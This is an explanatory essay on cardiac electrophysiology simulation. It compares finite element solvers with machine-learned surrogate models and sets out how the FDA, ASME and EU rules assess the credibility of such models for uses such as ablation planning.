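# The reliability of learned models in medical simulation, and why industry adopts them cautiously

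## How a heart is simulated, and what a learned model replaces

A cardiac simulation calculates how electricity, force or blood moves through a heart. Doctors use these simulations to plan procedures, and manufacturers use them to test implants before a patient receives one. Most simulations run on a solver, a program that approximately solves stated physical equations, usually on a mesh that divides the heart into small pieces. Solvers can be very slow. In *ECG analysis of ventricular fibrillation dynamics reflects ischaemic progression*, simulating about ten seconds of human heart activity took about 18 hours on supercomputers.

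A learned model, or surrogate, is a machine-learning model trained to imitate a solver, using either the solver's results or the equations it solves. Once trained, it can produce a result in milliseconds, but companies and regulators still mostly rely on solvers when a wrong result could hurt a patient. Following one heart simulation through a solver makes this tradeoff between speed and reliability easier to judge.

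### From a scan to a treatment plan

A heart attack can leave a scar in the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body. The dead tissue does not conduct electricity, but a border zone of damaged muscle around it still conducts slowly. An electrical wave can circle the scar and return to its starting point just as the muscle there is ready to fire again. This causes ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill. One treatment is catheter ablation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart and burns a small piece of the circuit. Finding the right piece is hard. Trayanova, Lyon and colleagues (2023), in *Computational modeling of cardiac electrophysiology and arrhythmogenesis*, note that doctors can pick inaccurate targets, and that new tachycardias can appear after the burns alter the heart.

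The model begins with an MRI scan and an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes scar show up bright. An analyst or a program traces the walls of the muscle, a step called segmentation, and then sorts the bright regions into scar and border zone. Arevalo and colleagues (2016), in *Arrhythmia risk stratification of patients after myocardial infarction using personalized heart models*, used a half-maximum rule: scar is whatever exceeds half the brightest signal, and the rest of the bright region is border zone. Galappaththige, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling*, describe another common rule, which compares each region with a sample of muscle. Tissue more than three standard deviations brighter than the sample is scar, and tissue between two and three is border zone. The two rules can therefore mark different areas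 of the same scan as scar.

Next, software fills the muscle with tetrahedra, averaging about 350 micrometres according to Trayanova and colleagues. It gives each one a fibre direction, because current runs more easily along muscle fibres than across them. Routine scans do not show the fibres, so most groups assign fibre directions using rules based on the heart's shape. Conductivities and cell properties usually come from the literature. A "patient-specific" heart therefore has the patient's own anatomy and scar, but much of the rest is based on an average person. In *Evaluation of an open-source pipeline to create patient-specific left atrial models*, five operators took about 17 minutes to build each model.

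Then the operator tries to provoke the arrhythmia. In *Genotype-specific Digital Twins for Arrhythmia Ablation Targeting in Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy*, researchers built heart models of 30 patients and paced each one from nine sites, for a total of 270 simulations. Where a circuit formed, they ablated its critical site in the model and paced again to check whether the original tachycardia persisted or a new one appeared. The result is a set of sites to ablate. Planning for one patient takes at least nine simulations, and more after each virtual ablation, so people want a faster method.

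### The equation and its sharp front

Many of these models solve the monodomain equation:

χ(C_m ∂V/∂t + I_ion) = ∇·(σ∇V) + I_stim

V is the voltage across the membrane of the heart cells. It is below −70 millivolts at rest and varies from place to place during a beat. C_m is the membrane's capacitance per unit area, so C_m ∂V/∂t is the current that charges the membrane. I_ion is the current that crosses the membrane through channels and pumps. It depends on V and on gating variables, which track how far the channels are open. Each gating variable has its own differential equation, and a detailed cell model may have dozens of these variables. χ is the membrane area per unit volume of tissue, and multiplying by χ converts currents per area into currents per volume.

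On the right-hand side, σ is the conductivity of the tissue. It is a tensor (in practice a small matrix) because it depends on direction. *A unified framework for geometry-independent operator learning in cardiac electrophysiology simulations* (Zhou, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) uses values four to ten times higher along the fibres of the atria, the heart's upper chambers, than across them. Differences in voltage drive current through the tissue, and ∇·(σ∇V) is the net current that flows into a point from its neighbours. I_stim is the current from a pacing electrode, again per unit volume. Current that reaches a point either charges the membrane there or crosses it. The fuller bidomain equations keep separate voltages for the inside and the outside of the cells. The monodomain version follows if the conductivities of the two spaces are proportional, and it takes much less computing.

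A wave spreads because current from excited neighbours raises V slightly, which opens sodium channels and makes V rise sharply. This upstroke takes about a millisecond, during which the wave travels roughly half a millimetre, so the change from rest to excitation occupies a strip about a millimetre wide or less. The mesh must be fine enough to resolve that strip, and the time step short enough to resolve the upstroke. *From bits to bedside* gives the general requirement as elements under 500 micrometres and steps under 50 microseconds. In the border zone of a scar, where this patient's circuit runs, the front shrinks to under 100 micrometres, so even a 350-micrometre element is wider than the front. If the elements are too coarse, the computed wave can slow down or stop for no physiological reason, and an arrhythmia that the patient really has may die out in the simulation.

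Refining the mesh takes much more computation, because halving the edge length of the tetrahedra multiplies their number by eight and usually requires a shorter time step. In the models of Galappaththige and colleagues, an average left ventricle had 1.15 million elements at an edge length of 1.03 millimetres and 69 million at 0.275 millimetres.

### Turning the equation into arithmetic

A computer cannot store a voltage at every point of a continuous heart. The finite element method stores it only at the corners of the mesh, the nodes, and interpolates in between. The method then requires the monodomain equation to hold in a weighted average around each node, which gives one equation per node. With a time step Δt, a typical scheme is:

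(χC_m M/Δt + K) Vⁿ⁺¹ = (χC_m M/Δt) Vⁿ − χ M I_ionⁿ + M I_stimⁿ

Here Vⁿ is the list of all node voltages at step n. The matrix M weights each node by the tissue around it, and the matrix K couples each node to its neighbours through σ. The right-hand side uses only values the computer already has. The computer solves the linear system for Vⁿ⁺¹, updates the gating variables at every node, then moves to the next step.

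The solver in *Liquid Fourier Latent Dynamics Networks for fast GPU-based numerical simulations* (2024) used 1,016,192 tetrahedra, 240,555 unknowns and steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Simulating one heartbeat of 0.6 seconds therefore means computing about 1.4 billion voltages over 6,000 steps. Simulations sometimes use longer steps than recommended, and this step is twice the maximum in *From bits to bedside*. *Novel bidomain partitioned strategies for the simulation of ventricular fibrillation dynamics* (2025) notes that computing time often limits studies to a few heartbeats.

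Pathmanathan and Gray (2013), in *Ensuring reliability of safety-critical clinical applications of computational cardiac models*, explain that the numerical error should fall to zero as the mesh and the time step become finer. A user who doubts an answer can therefore refine the mesh and see whether the answer stops changing.

Simplified physical models can also save time, so a learned model has to offer some advantage over them too. In *An efficient end-to-end computational framework* (2025), simulating one activation of the atria took 19 minutes with the monodomain equation and 27 seconds with a reaction-eikonal model, a simplified physical model that calculates arrival times from the local speed of the wave and so can use a coarser mesh.

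### Muscle and blood

An electrical signal triggers the heart's contraction. To compute how the heart squeezes, a solver finds the node displacements that balance the forces. Blood pressure pushes on the wall, and the muscle resists with its passive stiffness and the tension it develops once excited. Muscle stiffens as it stretches, which makes the equations nonlinear, so the solver has to repeat its linear solve several times in each time step. According to *Cardiac mechanics modeling* (2025), time steps of about one millisecond are short enough for the mechanics, while the electrical part needs steps of a fraction of a millisecond. Some solvers therefore run many small electrical steps within each mechanical step and pass the results from a fine mesh to a separate mesh for the mechanics.

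Blood-flow solvers compute velocity and pressure from the Navier–Stokes equations, which express conservation of mass and momentum in a fluid. The best-known medical example is HeartFlow, commercial software that uses CT images of the coronary arteries to assess how narrowings affect flow. *Challenges and opportunities in uncertainty quantification for healthcare and biological systems* (Kimpton, Paun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining imaging, flow computation and machine learning, so the distinction between solver and learned model is already unclear in practice. *A paradigm shift toward full-cycle management of atrial fibrillation* reviews another application, simulating flow in the left atrium to estimate the risk of a clot.

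### Four kinds of learned model

The simplest learned model is a regression that predicts one or a few numbers rather than the state of the whole heart. The modeller picks a spread of input settings x₁, …, xₙ, runs the solver on each, and fits a fast-to-evaluate function to the results f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The inputs might be two conductivities and the output the time at which the wave reaches the far end of the ventricle. Kimpton and colleagues list Gaussian processes, polynomial chaos (a series of polynomials in the uncertain inputs) and neural networks as the usual tools. A Gaussian process predicts by weighting the training results, the nearby ones most heavily, and gives a standard deviation that grows away from the training points.

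Reduced-order networks keep the picture but compress it. In the older, non-neural approach, the modeller stacks up many solver results and extracts a few patterns whose weighted sums reproduce most of them, after which only the weights need computing. A travelling front is awkward for fixed patterns, since it looks different in every position. *A Neural Latent Dynamics Approach for Solving Inverse Problems in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2026) uses two networks, and trains them on a limited set of high-fidelity simulations. The first advances a short list of hidden numbers s through time:

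s(t + Δt) = s(t) + Δt · N(s(t), p)

where N is the network and p holds the settings of the case, such as where the stimulus is. The second network converts s into the observable output. The computer still steps through time, but it carries a few variables instead of 240,555.

A physics-informed network can do without solver runs altogether. It takes a position and a time and returns V. During training, the computer picks many points in the heart and calculates how badly the network violates the equation at each:

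r = χ(C_m ∂V/∂t + I_ion) − ∇·(σ∇V) − I_stim

Training then adjusts the network to reduce the average of r², along with any mismatch with the starting state, the boundary conditions and any available measurements. The trained network gives the voltage at any point and time in one heart under one set of conditions. It generally has to be retrained for another patient. *Physics-Informed Neural Operators for Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2025) applies the physics-informed approach to neural operators, which can take the conditions as an input.

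A neural operator maps a whole input field to a whole output field. Zhou and colleagues built theirs from simulations of 147 left atria, each with seven pacing sites and 300 combinations of conductivity. The resulting 308,700 monodomain simulations took about a minute each, or 27 days in total on eight graphics processors. They used anatomical landmarks to flatten every atrium onto the same square grid, so that each grid point corresponds to roughly the same part of every atrium. The network takes the anatomy, conductivities and pacing site on this grid and returns a map of activation times, which are when the wave first reaches each point. It does this in 0.12 milliseconds, around half a million times faster than the solver, with a mean error of about 5 milliseconds relative to the solver's map.

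The network is faster than the solver, but it maps only when the wave first arrives at each point. The doctor treating the ablation patient needs a different output, because a map of first arrivals cannot show a wave that keeps circling. The network's accuracy also improved when the researchers removed fibre direction from the inputs, although the solver had used fibres to produce the training data. They attribute this to the fibres having come from an atlas and adding little to what the coordinates already supplied. That is reasonable, but without fibre direction as an input, the network would produce the same map for two patients with the same anatomy and different fibres.

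### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Suppose a doctor wants to know how long a wave takes to travel from the tip of this patient's left ventricle to its base, and the solver's answer is 100 milliseconds. (The number is invented for the example.)

Verification checks whether the software solved the stated equations correctly, and it needs no patient data. One part is testing the code on a standard problem. Heart modellers share a benchmark in which a wave crosses a block of tissue, 20 by 7 by 3 millimetres, from one corner to the opposite one. The solver in *svMultiPhysics* (2026) gave a crossing time of 40.25 milliseconds on its finest mesh, within the range of 37.8 to 48.7 that the original solvers produced at that resolution. That range is 11 milliseconds wide, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring. The other part is solving the patient's own case again on finer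 meshes. Galappaththige and colleagues did this for 24 left ventricles. With elements of 426 micrometres, the results for 23 of them were within 0.14 milliseconds per centimetre of those on the finest mesh. The other differed by 0.46 for reasons the researchers could not explain, so a mesh that suits one patient may not suit another.

Validation checks whether the patient's wave really takes 100 milliseconds, which a doctor could time with electrodes on a catheter. If the measured time is 120 milliseconds and verification went well, a finer mesh will not help, because the fault lies in the scar, the conductivities, the equation itself or the measurement. Pathmanathan and Gray insist that nobody should call a model "validated" without qualification. At best, it is credible for a stated context of use, meaning its role in answering one specific question.

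Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the 100 milliseconds would move if the inputs were somewhat wrong. The modeller draws conductivities and scar boundaries from their plausible ranges, solves each version, and reports the spread, say 85 to 125 milliseconds. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* applies this to ablation by simulating several versions of an uncertain scar and combining the resulting circuits into a heatmap of targets. With a full solver, a thousand runs at 19 minutes each take 13 days. Galappaththige and colleagues report that clinical tools typically skip this step for new patients because it takes too much computation. Making the step practical may be the best argument for learned models. Pathmanathan and Gray wrote in 2013 that a simple model with its uncertainty worked out can be far more useful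 than a complex model without that analysis.

A learned model adds a layer of error of its own. If T is the arrival time, then:

|T_learned − T_patient| ≤ |T_learned − T_solver| + |T_solver − T_equation| + |T_equation − T_patient|

The first term on the right is the imitation error. The second is the numerical error, which verification addresses, and the third is the gap between the equation and the patient, which only measurements can reveal. A network that copied its solver perfectly would still reproduce the solver's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues measured the first term, and they say that comparison with clinical recordings is still essential.

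### Three uses of simulation

How much each of these errors matters depends on what the simulation is used for. Pathmanathan (2024) distinguishes several uses in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Three of them are relevant here.

The first is a virtual test of a device. His example is a test of whether a device would resist fatigue fracture under the worst load its makers expect. Engineers can combine the simulation with laboratory fatigue tests, so the decision rarely depends on the model alone.

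Software that simulates a patient for a clinician is a harder case, because it has to work on people its developers have never seen, and an error can harm one of them. HeartFlow and the ablation planner are both examples. The FDA has let researchers at Johns Hopkins University use simulated hearts to guide treatment in ten patients, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *To fix a patient's irregular heartbeat, doctors first tested its digital 'twin'*.

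In an in silico trial, researchers try a device or treatment on a cohort of simulated patients. (*In silico trials*, by Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), uses the phrase more broadly, for any simulation used to evaluate a new medical product.) The FDA expects such trials to replace or supplement some trials on people, according to its *Credibility of Computational Models Program* page. Galappaththige and colleagues ran such a trial on their 24 simulated ventricles and reproduced an earlier finding that pacing close to a scar produces more of the steep electrical gradients that can set off tachycardia than pacing 4.5 centimetres away. They argue that an error in one virtual patient may not change such a conclusion, unless the study is looking for the worst case.

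The same network could be good enough for one job and dangerous in another, depending on how much the decision relies on it and how much harm a mistake would cause. For the patient with the scar, both the reliance and the potential harm are high. The solver may need hours, while a learned model could simulate thousands of burns in the time it takes to prepare the catheter. What evidence would justify relying on the faster model when an error could injure someone?

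## What regulators and standards bodies ask of a simulation

Regulators ask for more evidence when more is at stake, rather than requiring every simulation to pass the same test. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set out this principle for medical devices in its 2018 standard, V&V 40 (for verification and validation). The FDA published its own guidance based on that standard in November 2023.

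Both documents concern models based on physical equations, so a company has to work out how much of them applies to a learned model. Newer documents on artificial intelligence help somewhat. All of these texts are evidence of what regulators want to see, but not of how accurate learned models are.

### Why the FDA extended the ASME standard

ASME now calls the standard VVUQ 40. Its central idea, according to ASME's March 2026 list of standards, is that the credibility a model needs should match how heavily a decision relies on it and what happens if the decision is wrong. In one of ASME's worked examples, a simulation picks out the worst-case size for fatigue of a tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee, and engineers then test that size physically. If the simulation is wrong, they may test the wrong size, but they still do a physical test before the tray is used in patients.

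V&V 40 works best when engineers can check a model on a laboratory bench. Pathmanathan gives the example of a metal implant that heats up during an MRI scan. Measuring the damage inside patients would be very difficult, but engineers can measure the heating in a test rig. They have no test rig containing the scarred heart of the ablation patient, and the useful measurements come from catheters and ECGs. The FDA's *Workflow for Assessing the Credibility of Patient-Specific Modeling in Medical Device Software* (2025) also describes the difficulty of applying V&V 40 to models that need clinical data.

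The 2023 guidance therefore admits more kinds of evidence. It is also meant to address a practical problem: according to the FDA's summary, companies often submit simulations without a clear rationale for trusting them. The recommendations are not legally binding, and "should" means only that the agency suggests something. Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA team that reviews devices, said at Pathmanathan's 2024 presentation that the amount of evidence for well-established uses should hardly change, and that he expected the biggest effect on novel uses.

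### The nine steps

The company first states the question of interest, which must be about the device or the patient rather than the model, and must be narrower than "Is the device safe?" The company then describes the context of use, which covers what it will simulate, where the inputs come from, which outputs matter, and what other evidence will help answer the question.

The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. The company rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with bench, animal or clinical data. Decision consequence is how badly a wrong answer could hurt a patient, and how likely that harm is. The company then plots the two ratings on a chart to find the overall risk level, such as low, medium or high.

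Pathmanathan told an engineer at the presentation that this step does not judge how robust the model is. The company assumes that the decision turns out to be wrong and considers the consequences. An excellent model and a poor one therefore have the same model risk if they do the same job. The model's quality is judged only afterwards, from the evidence.

In the fourth step, the company chooses that evidence. The FDA sorts it into eight categories, which Pathmanathan lists without ranking. The heart examples here are illustrations.

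| Category | What it could be for a heart model |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Tests of the software on standard problems, such as the shared benchmark block of tissue |
| 2. Calibration | A close fit to the recordings that the modellers used to tune the conductivities |
| 3. Bench validation | Agreement with wave speeds in laboratory tissue |
| 4. In vivo validation | Agreement with arrival times in living patients or animals |
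| 5. Population-based validation | A virtual cohort whose spread of results matches that of real patients |
| 6. Emergent behaviour | Realistic circling waves that nobody programmed in |
| 7. Plausibility | Reasons for choosing the monodomain equation and its inputs |
| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty quantification for the context of use | Finer meshes and varied inputs, tried on the very simulations that inform the decision |

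The FDA recommends that every submission cover code verification, numerical error and the model's ability to reproduce the real world. A company would normally support that ability with validation from categories 3 to 5, but the agency also allows "other evidence" from categories 2, 6 and 7. In principle, a company could therefore submit a model that it has never compared with independent measurements. This would be weak support for anything important, since calibration only shows that a model can match the data used to fit it.

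Next the company sets goals. It breaks each kind of evidence into factors and sets out grades of rigour for each. For the number of samples in a bench test, the lowest grade is one sample, the middle is several but too few for statistics, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. A medium model risk can justify the middle grade. If the risk falls between two grades, Pathmanathan says the higher one is the default, although a company may argue for any grade.

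In the sixth step, the company explains why the planned evidence would be adequate. The FDA recommends sending it the plan at this point in a Q-Submission, a formal request for feedback. The company then carries out the plan and uses the results to reassess whether the evidence is adequate. It considers whether the tests covered every feature of the model that matters and how close the predictions come to the threshold at which the decision would change. If the company missed one of its goals, it can still argue that the evidence is sufficient. The ninth step is a report on the model's credibility, separate from the report on the simulation results.

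### One heart model in two jobs

Suppose a company makes pacing leads, the wires that stimulate the heart, and wants to know whether a new lead still works when its tip sits beside a scar. Using a model of the ventricles like the one used for the ablation patient, its engineers simulate hundreds of positions and find the few where pacing is most likely to fail. They then test those positions in animal hearts kept alive in the laboratory, and the company bases its answer mainly on those tests. A real company would also discuss the risk levels with the FDA.

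Later the company puts the same model into software that uses a patient's scan to show the doctor where to burn. The doctor has no other information for choosing the target.

| | Testing the lead | Planning the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does the lead start a beat at its lowest setting beside a scar? | Which tissue should the doctor burn to stop this patient's tachycardia? |
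| Other evidence | Laboratory tests of the lead | None |
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High: pacing could fail in a patient who depends on it | High: the tachycardia could return and kill the patient |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Validation | Several laboratory hearts | Enough patients for a statistical conclusion |
| Numerical error | Finer meshes for a few typical ventricles | Evidence that the mesh suits patients the developers have never seen |

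A wrong answer could be fatal in both jobs, so the difference in model risk comes entirely from model influence. If the simulation ranks the positions badly, the company could still discover in laboratory tests that the lead fails. With the ablation software, the doctor burns the site it selects, even if that site is wrong.

The type of evidence changes along with the amount. A bench test can support the lead, but for a clinical tool it often makes sense to validate only against clinical or animal data, according to Pathmanathan. The FDA also has to judge how the software will perform after its release, on scans that have not been taken yet. This makes numerical error harder to handle. An outlier like the one Galappaththige and colleagues found when they refined their meshes might not affect the choice of test positions for a lead, but in the ablation software the outlier could be the patient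 being treated.

The company could lower the model influence without changing the software. If the doctor also maps the heart with a catheter and treats the software's answer as extra information, the influence "might be on the lower end", in Pathmanathan's words. That is reasonable as long as doctors actually weigh both sources. If they are short of time and just follow the software, the model has more influence in the clinic than the company stated in its submission. Companies have an incentive to describe their software as supplementary, so the claim deserves some scrutiny.

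Someone at the presentation asked whether a company could win approval for a class III device, the FDA's highest risk class, using simulations and no clinical trial. Donaldson answered that it was possible in theory but would be "a hard road to travel", because influence and consequence would both be at or near their maximum. He thought it would be easier to combine a smaller amount of real clinical data with simulated patients, using Bayesian statistics.

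### No pass mark and no certified solver

These documents don't set a limit on how many milliseconds of error are acceptable. According to Pathmanathan, the guidance does not cover the specific level of credibility that a submission needs. Companies have to settle that with the FDA case by case. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist on the panel, added that V&V 40 does not give a way to calculate a final credibility score, and that the matter often depends on a justification that can be "somewhat subjective".

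A single limit for all heart models would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. An arrival time that is off by five milliseconds may not affect where a doctor burns heart tissue in one patient, but may move the target in another whose circuit is smaller.

ESRD, which sells simulation software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, argues that standards of this kind check whether engineers followed the right process, and that a model can comply fully without anyone knowing whether its predictions are accurate enough for the decision. This criticism is only partly fair to the FDA, which does ask companies to compare predictions with decision thresholds. But each company chooses its own threshold and writes its own argument, so two companies with equally accurate models could present very different cases.

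The documents call for verification evidence, and a mesh study is a standard way to provide it. They do not call for a certified result, meaning one with a proven bound on its numerical error. A company that uses a commercial solver does not have to prove the code correct. According to the consultancy RegDesk, the FDA recommends referring to the software maker's own information about quality assurance and code verification.

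Conventional solvers have a regulatory advantage over learned models because engineers and reviewers already agree on what counts as evidence about numerical error, and any competent user can produce that evidence. The advantage does not come from anyone having certified the solvers.

### What happens to a network trained on a solver

The 2023 guidance covers physics-based and mechanistic models. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes the December 2021 draft as specifically including mechanistic models of physiological processes, so a heart solver is clearly covered. The guidance does not cover machine learning on its own, and in a hybrid of physics and machine learning it covers only the physical components.

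Pathmanathan's slides give a network trained on solver results as an example of a hybrid. That label does not help the developer much, because the guidance covers the solver that produced the training data but not the network that produces the answer for the patient.

In January 2024, an audience member, Lane Desborough, asked how a company should assess a simulation that combines physical and data-driven models. Pathmanathan recommended "decoupling as much as possible", with the guidance used for the physical part and the FDA's other resources for the data-driven part. He also advised talking to the agency early. One Q-Submission can cover both parts. He said he hoped the FDA would release more specific guidance on hybrid models.

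Engineers can test some hybrids of a conventional solver and a learned model in stages. In a heart solver, for example, a network might replace only the cell model, the part that calculates the current through the membrane. Engineers can first compare the network with the original cell model in isolation. They can then put it into the solver and refine the mesh as usual, because the solver still computes how the electrical wave spreads.

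Now take the atrial network of Zhou and colleagues. The solver did all its work before training ended, and when someone uses the network on a new patient, no physical component runs. The developer can still split the evidence in two, by validating the solver against patients and then measuring the network against the solver. If the solver's arrival time is within 10 milliseconds of the patient's and the network's is within 5 milliseconds of the solver's, the network is within 15 milliseconds of the patient. (These numbers are invented too.)

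The sum is valid only if both figures hold for the same patient and the same place in the heart, but developers usually have only averages. A network with a mean error of 5 milliseconds can be off by 40 milliseconds at one point in one patient, possibly the point the doctor wants to burn.

Calculation verification is harder still, because a trained network has no mesh to refine. Evaluating it on a finer grid gives more values of the same learned function, which need not be any closer to the solution of the equation. The developer could run the solver on the new patient as a check, but then the network saves no time. Zhou and colleagues' network can't even be run on the benchmark for code verification, because it relies on anatomical landmarks and the benchmark is a rectangular block of tissue, which has none.

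Physics-informed networks, which may use no solver, fit the scheme even less well. A developer could reasonably call the equation a first-principles component, but no one can take it out and run it separately.

The developer has two other options. One is to compare the network's predictions directly with patient outcomes, without using the solver. This measures the whole error at once, but it requires many patients and cannot check everything an ablation planner predicts, because a doctor burns one set of sites in each patient and never learns what the alternatives would have done.

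The other option is to use the network only to narrow the search. It could search through thousands of possible burns and pass the best ten to a solver, which would simulate each one before the doctor sees a recommendation. A network error could then exclude a better target, but it could not by itself cause a bad one to be recommended. The final answer would come from a solver, which the 2023 guidance covers. This arrangement loses some of the network's speed advantage, but it is probably the easiest to defend under the current documents when model risk is high.

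### The FDA's newer documents on AI

In January 2025 the FDA published two drafts that fill part of the gap. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the one about drugs, describes seven steps for assessing an AI model. The first three are to define the question of interest, define the context of use and assess the model risk. According to a footnote, these steps come from V&V 40, which ASME developed for physics-based models. So the FDA evidently thinks this part of the framework also applies to machine learning.

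The draft differs in the evidence it calls for, which is a description of the model, the data behind it, the training and the evaluation. It also states that training data should be relevant, which includes being representative of the patients, and reliable, which includes being accurate and traceable. The developer of a network trained on a solver can generate as many simulated hearts for training as the computing budget allows, and can check their accuracy with a mesh study. However, more computing does not ensure that those hearts resemble the hearts of the patients who will come to the clinic.

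The other draft covers medical devices that contain AI. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes it as a 67-page document covering a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after release. It is the closest match for an ablation planner that contains a network. None of the three documents directly covers a network that a company uses only internally, to test a pacing lead virtually. The network is not part of a device, the lead is not a drug, and the 2023 guidance excludes machine learning. The drug draft offers some help, since a footnote says its recommendations may be relevant to other medical products.

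These documents are drafts, though some secondary sources treat them as final. The device document was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put it on the B-list, for documents the agency publishes if it has the resources. The US health department's website also lists the FDA document on drugs as a draft.

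The FDA's final guidance on changing an AI device after approval is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). RAPS (2024) reported the first final version in December 2024, and the current one dates from August 2025. A learned model is likely to change often, as the developer adds new hearts to the training data or replaces the solver that generated the data. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess each one, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time.

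Such a plan could suit a learned heart model. A developer might commit in advance to retraining the network on more scar shapes, and to releasing the new version only if its error stays below a stated limit on a fixed set of test hearts. The developer would again propose the limit. The plan covers later versions, so the first version would still need to be approved in some other way.

### ASME's unfinished framework for machine learning

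ASME has a subcommittee for machine learning, VVUQ 70, and its chair has described a possible framework for assessing the credibility of machine-learned models. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, by Joshua Kaizer, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists the difficulties of creating one. Machine learning has so many applications that one framework may be too general to help with any of them. Engineers have also fitted models to data for more than a century, so it is not obvious why the newer ones need special treatment. And existing frameworks rely on experts' experience, which may not prepare anyone for an unfamiliar kind of error.

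Kaizer considers only models that predict physical values, which would include a network that predicts arrival times. He starts with axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and works out what a developer would have to demonstrate for each. He intends the framework to cover solvers too, because he treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people know more than can be learned from the current data.

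The FDA's approach is nearly the reverse, since it separates the two kinds of model and then has trouble with models that fall in between. A common framework would suit networks trained on solvers, because nobody would have to decide which kind they are. It would also make clear that the network's developer needs a substitute for knowledge of the equation, which lets a solver's user predict how the error will shrink on a finer mesh.

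For now, VVUQ 70 is a proposal in a conference talk. ASME's March 2026 list includes standards for solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, nuclear scaling and medical devices, but not VVUQ 70. The closest document is VVUQ 60.1, a guideline for choosing simulation software, whether the software is based on theory or on empirical data. It helps a buyer decide whether a tool suits a task, which is a much narrower question than whether to trust the tool's answer for a patient.

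### Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Private organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, assess most devices that carry significant risk. The Regulation requires manufacturers to consider, where appropriate, the results of modelling research already shown to be valid. It does not set out a procedure like the FDA's nine steps, so manufacturers have to organise the argument themselves, and V&V 40 is an obvious template.

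The Regulation requires more scrutiny of devices that could cause more harm. Software that informs treatment falls into class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible damage. An ablation planner would probably belong there whether it used a solver or a network. Devices with certificates under the previous rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 for class III and the end of 2028 for most lower classes, if they meet certain conditions.

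The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The manufacturer must then use representative training data, provide for human oversight, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that accuracy in the instructions. Like the FDA, the Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. As adopted, it applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements.

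A learned heart model might not count as AI under the Act. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some machine learning that speeds up traditional physics-based simulations. Their example is weather forecasting, where networks approximate processes such as cloud formation. A developer could argue that a network imitating a heart solver does the same thing. However, the guidelines are not binding, and a company would take a considerable legal risk by relying on a weather example for software that shows a doctor where to burn heart tissue.

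## What can be proved about a conventional solver's answer

People who prefer conventional solvers sometimes call them "mathematically certified". This can mean that a theorem guarantees convergence, so the error shrinks to zero as the mesh gets finer. It can also mean that the error in a particular run has a proven limit. Or it can mean only that a company develops the software under a quality system, with written requirements, a record of changes and regular tests.

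The doctor cannot determine from a convergence theorem whether the mesh for the patient with the scar is fine enough. A certified result would show this, but heart solvers almost never provide one. A quality system makes programming mistakes less likely, and Galappaththige and colleagues note that software quality assurance, the first credibility factor in the ASME standard, applies to patient-specific models as much as to any others.

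*svMultiPhysics*, for example, is a line-by-line translation of an older heart solver from Fortran into C++. The two languages number arrays differently and give variables different starting values, so even a careful translation can produce different results. The developers therefore compared the new program's results with the old one's. In one test, which simulated a flexible beam flapping in a stream of fluid, the flapping frequencies differed by 0.65%. This comparison is good practice, but it could miss a mistake carried over from the old program's equations.

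### The best answer on the mesh

Much of the mathematical case for finite elements rests on a lemma that the French mathematician Jean Céa published in 1964. It is easiest to explain for steady electrical conduction, where the potential u satisfies ∇·(σ∇u) = 0 and the electrodes have fixed voltages. A mesh can represent only certain functions, such as those that are linear within each tetrahedron, and the true u is almost never one of them. The distance between two potentials can be defined as:

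‖u − v‖² = ∫ σ|∇u − ∇v|²

Céa's lemma then gives

‖u − u_h‖ ≤ ‖u − v_h‖

where u_h is the finite element answer and v_h is any other function on the same mesh with the right electrode voltages. In other words, no function on the mesh is closer to the true potential than the one the solver finds, even though the solver has no access to the true potential. (For some other elliptic problems, the right-hand side also has a constant factor.)

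The finite element equations make the error u − u_h perpendicular, in this measure of distance, to every adjustment that the mesh allows. No adjustment can therefore bring u_h closer to u, just as no point on a plane is closer to a point above it than the foot of the perpendicular.

A finer mesh can represent functions that are closer to u, so the error falls. If u is smooth and the elements use polynomials of degree k, halving the element size divides this error by about 2ᵏ. But the error also depends on how sharply u bends, and u is unknown, so an engineer cannot use the theorem alone to choose the number of elements. Sharp features also slow convergence. Where a metal electrode meets an insulator, the potential changes like the square root of the distance from the edge, and higher-degree polynomials help much less there.

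The lemma does not cover a travelling wave. Mathematicians have also proved convergence for many time-dependent equations, but the constants in those theorems usually grow quickly with the length of the simulation. The theorems support using the method, but they give no useful error bound for one patient's heartbeat.

### Testing the code, then the mesh

All of this assumes the programmer implemented the method correctly. Pathmanathan and Gray distinguish programming error, which good software practice can avoid or find, from numerical error, which remains even in a correct program. They consider verification especially difficult for heart solvers that simulate a spreading wave.

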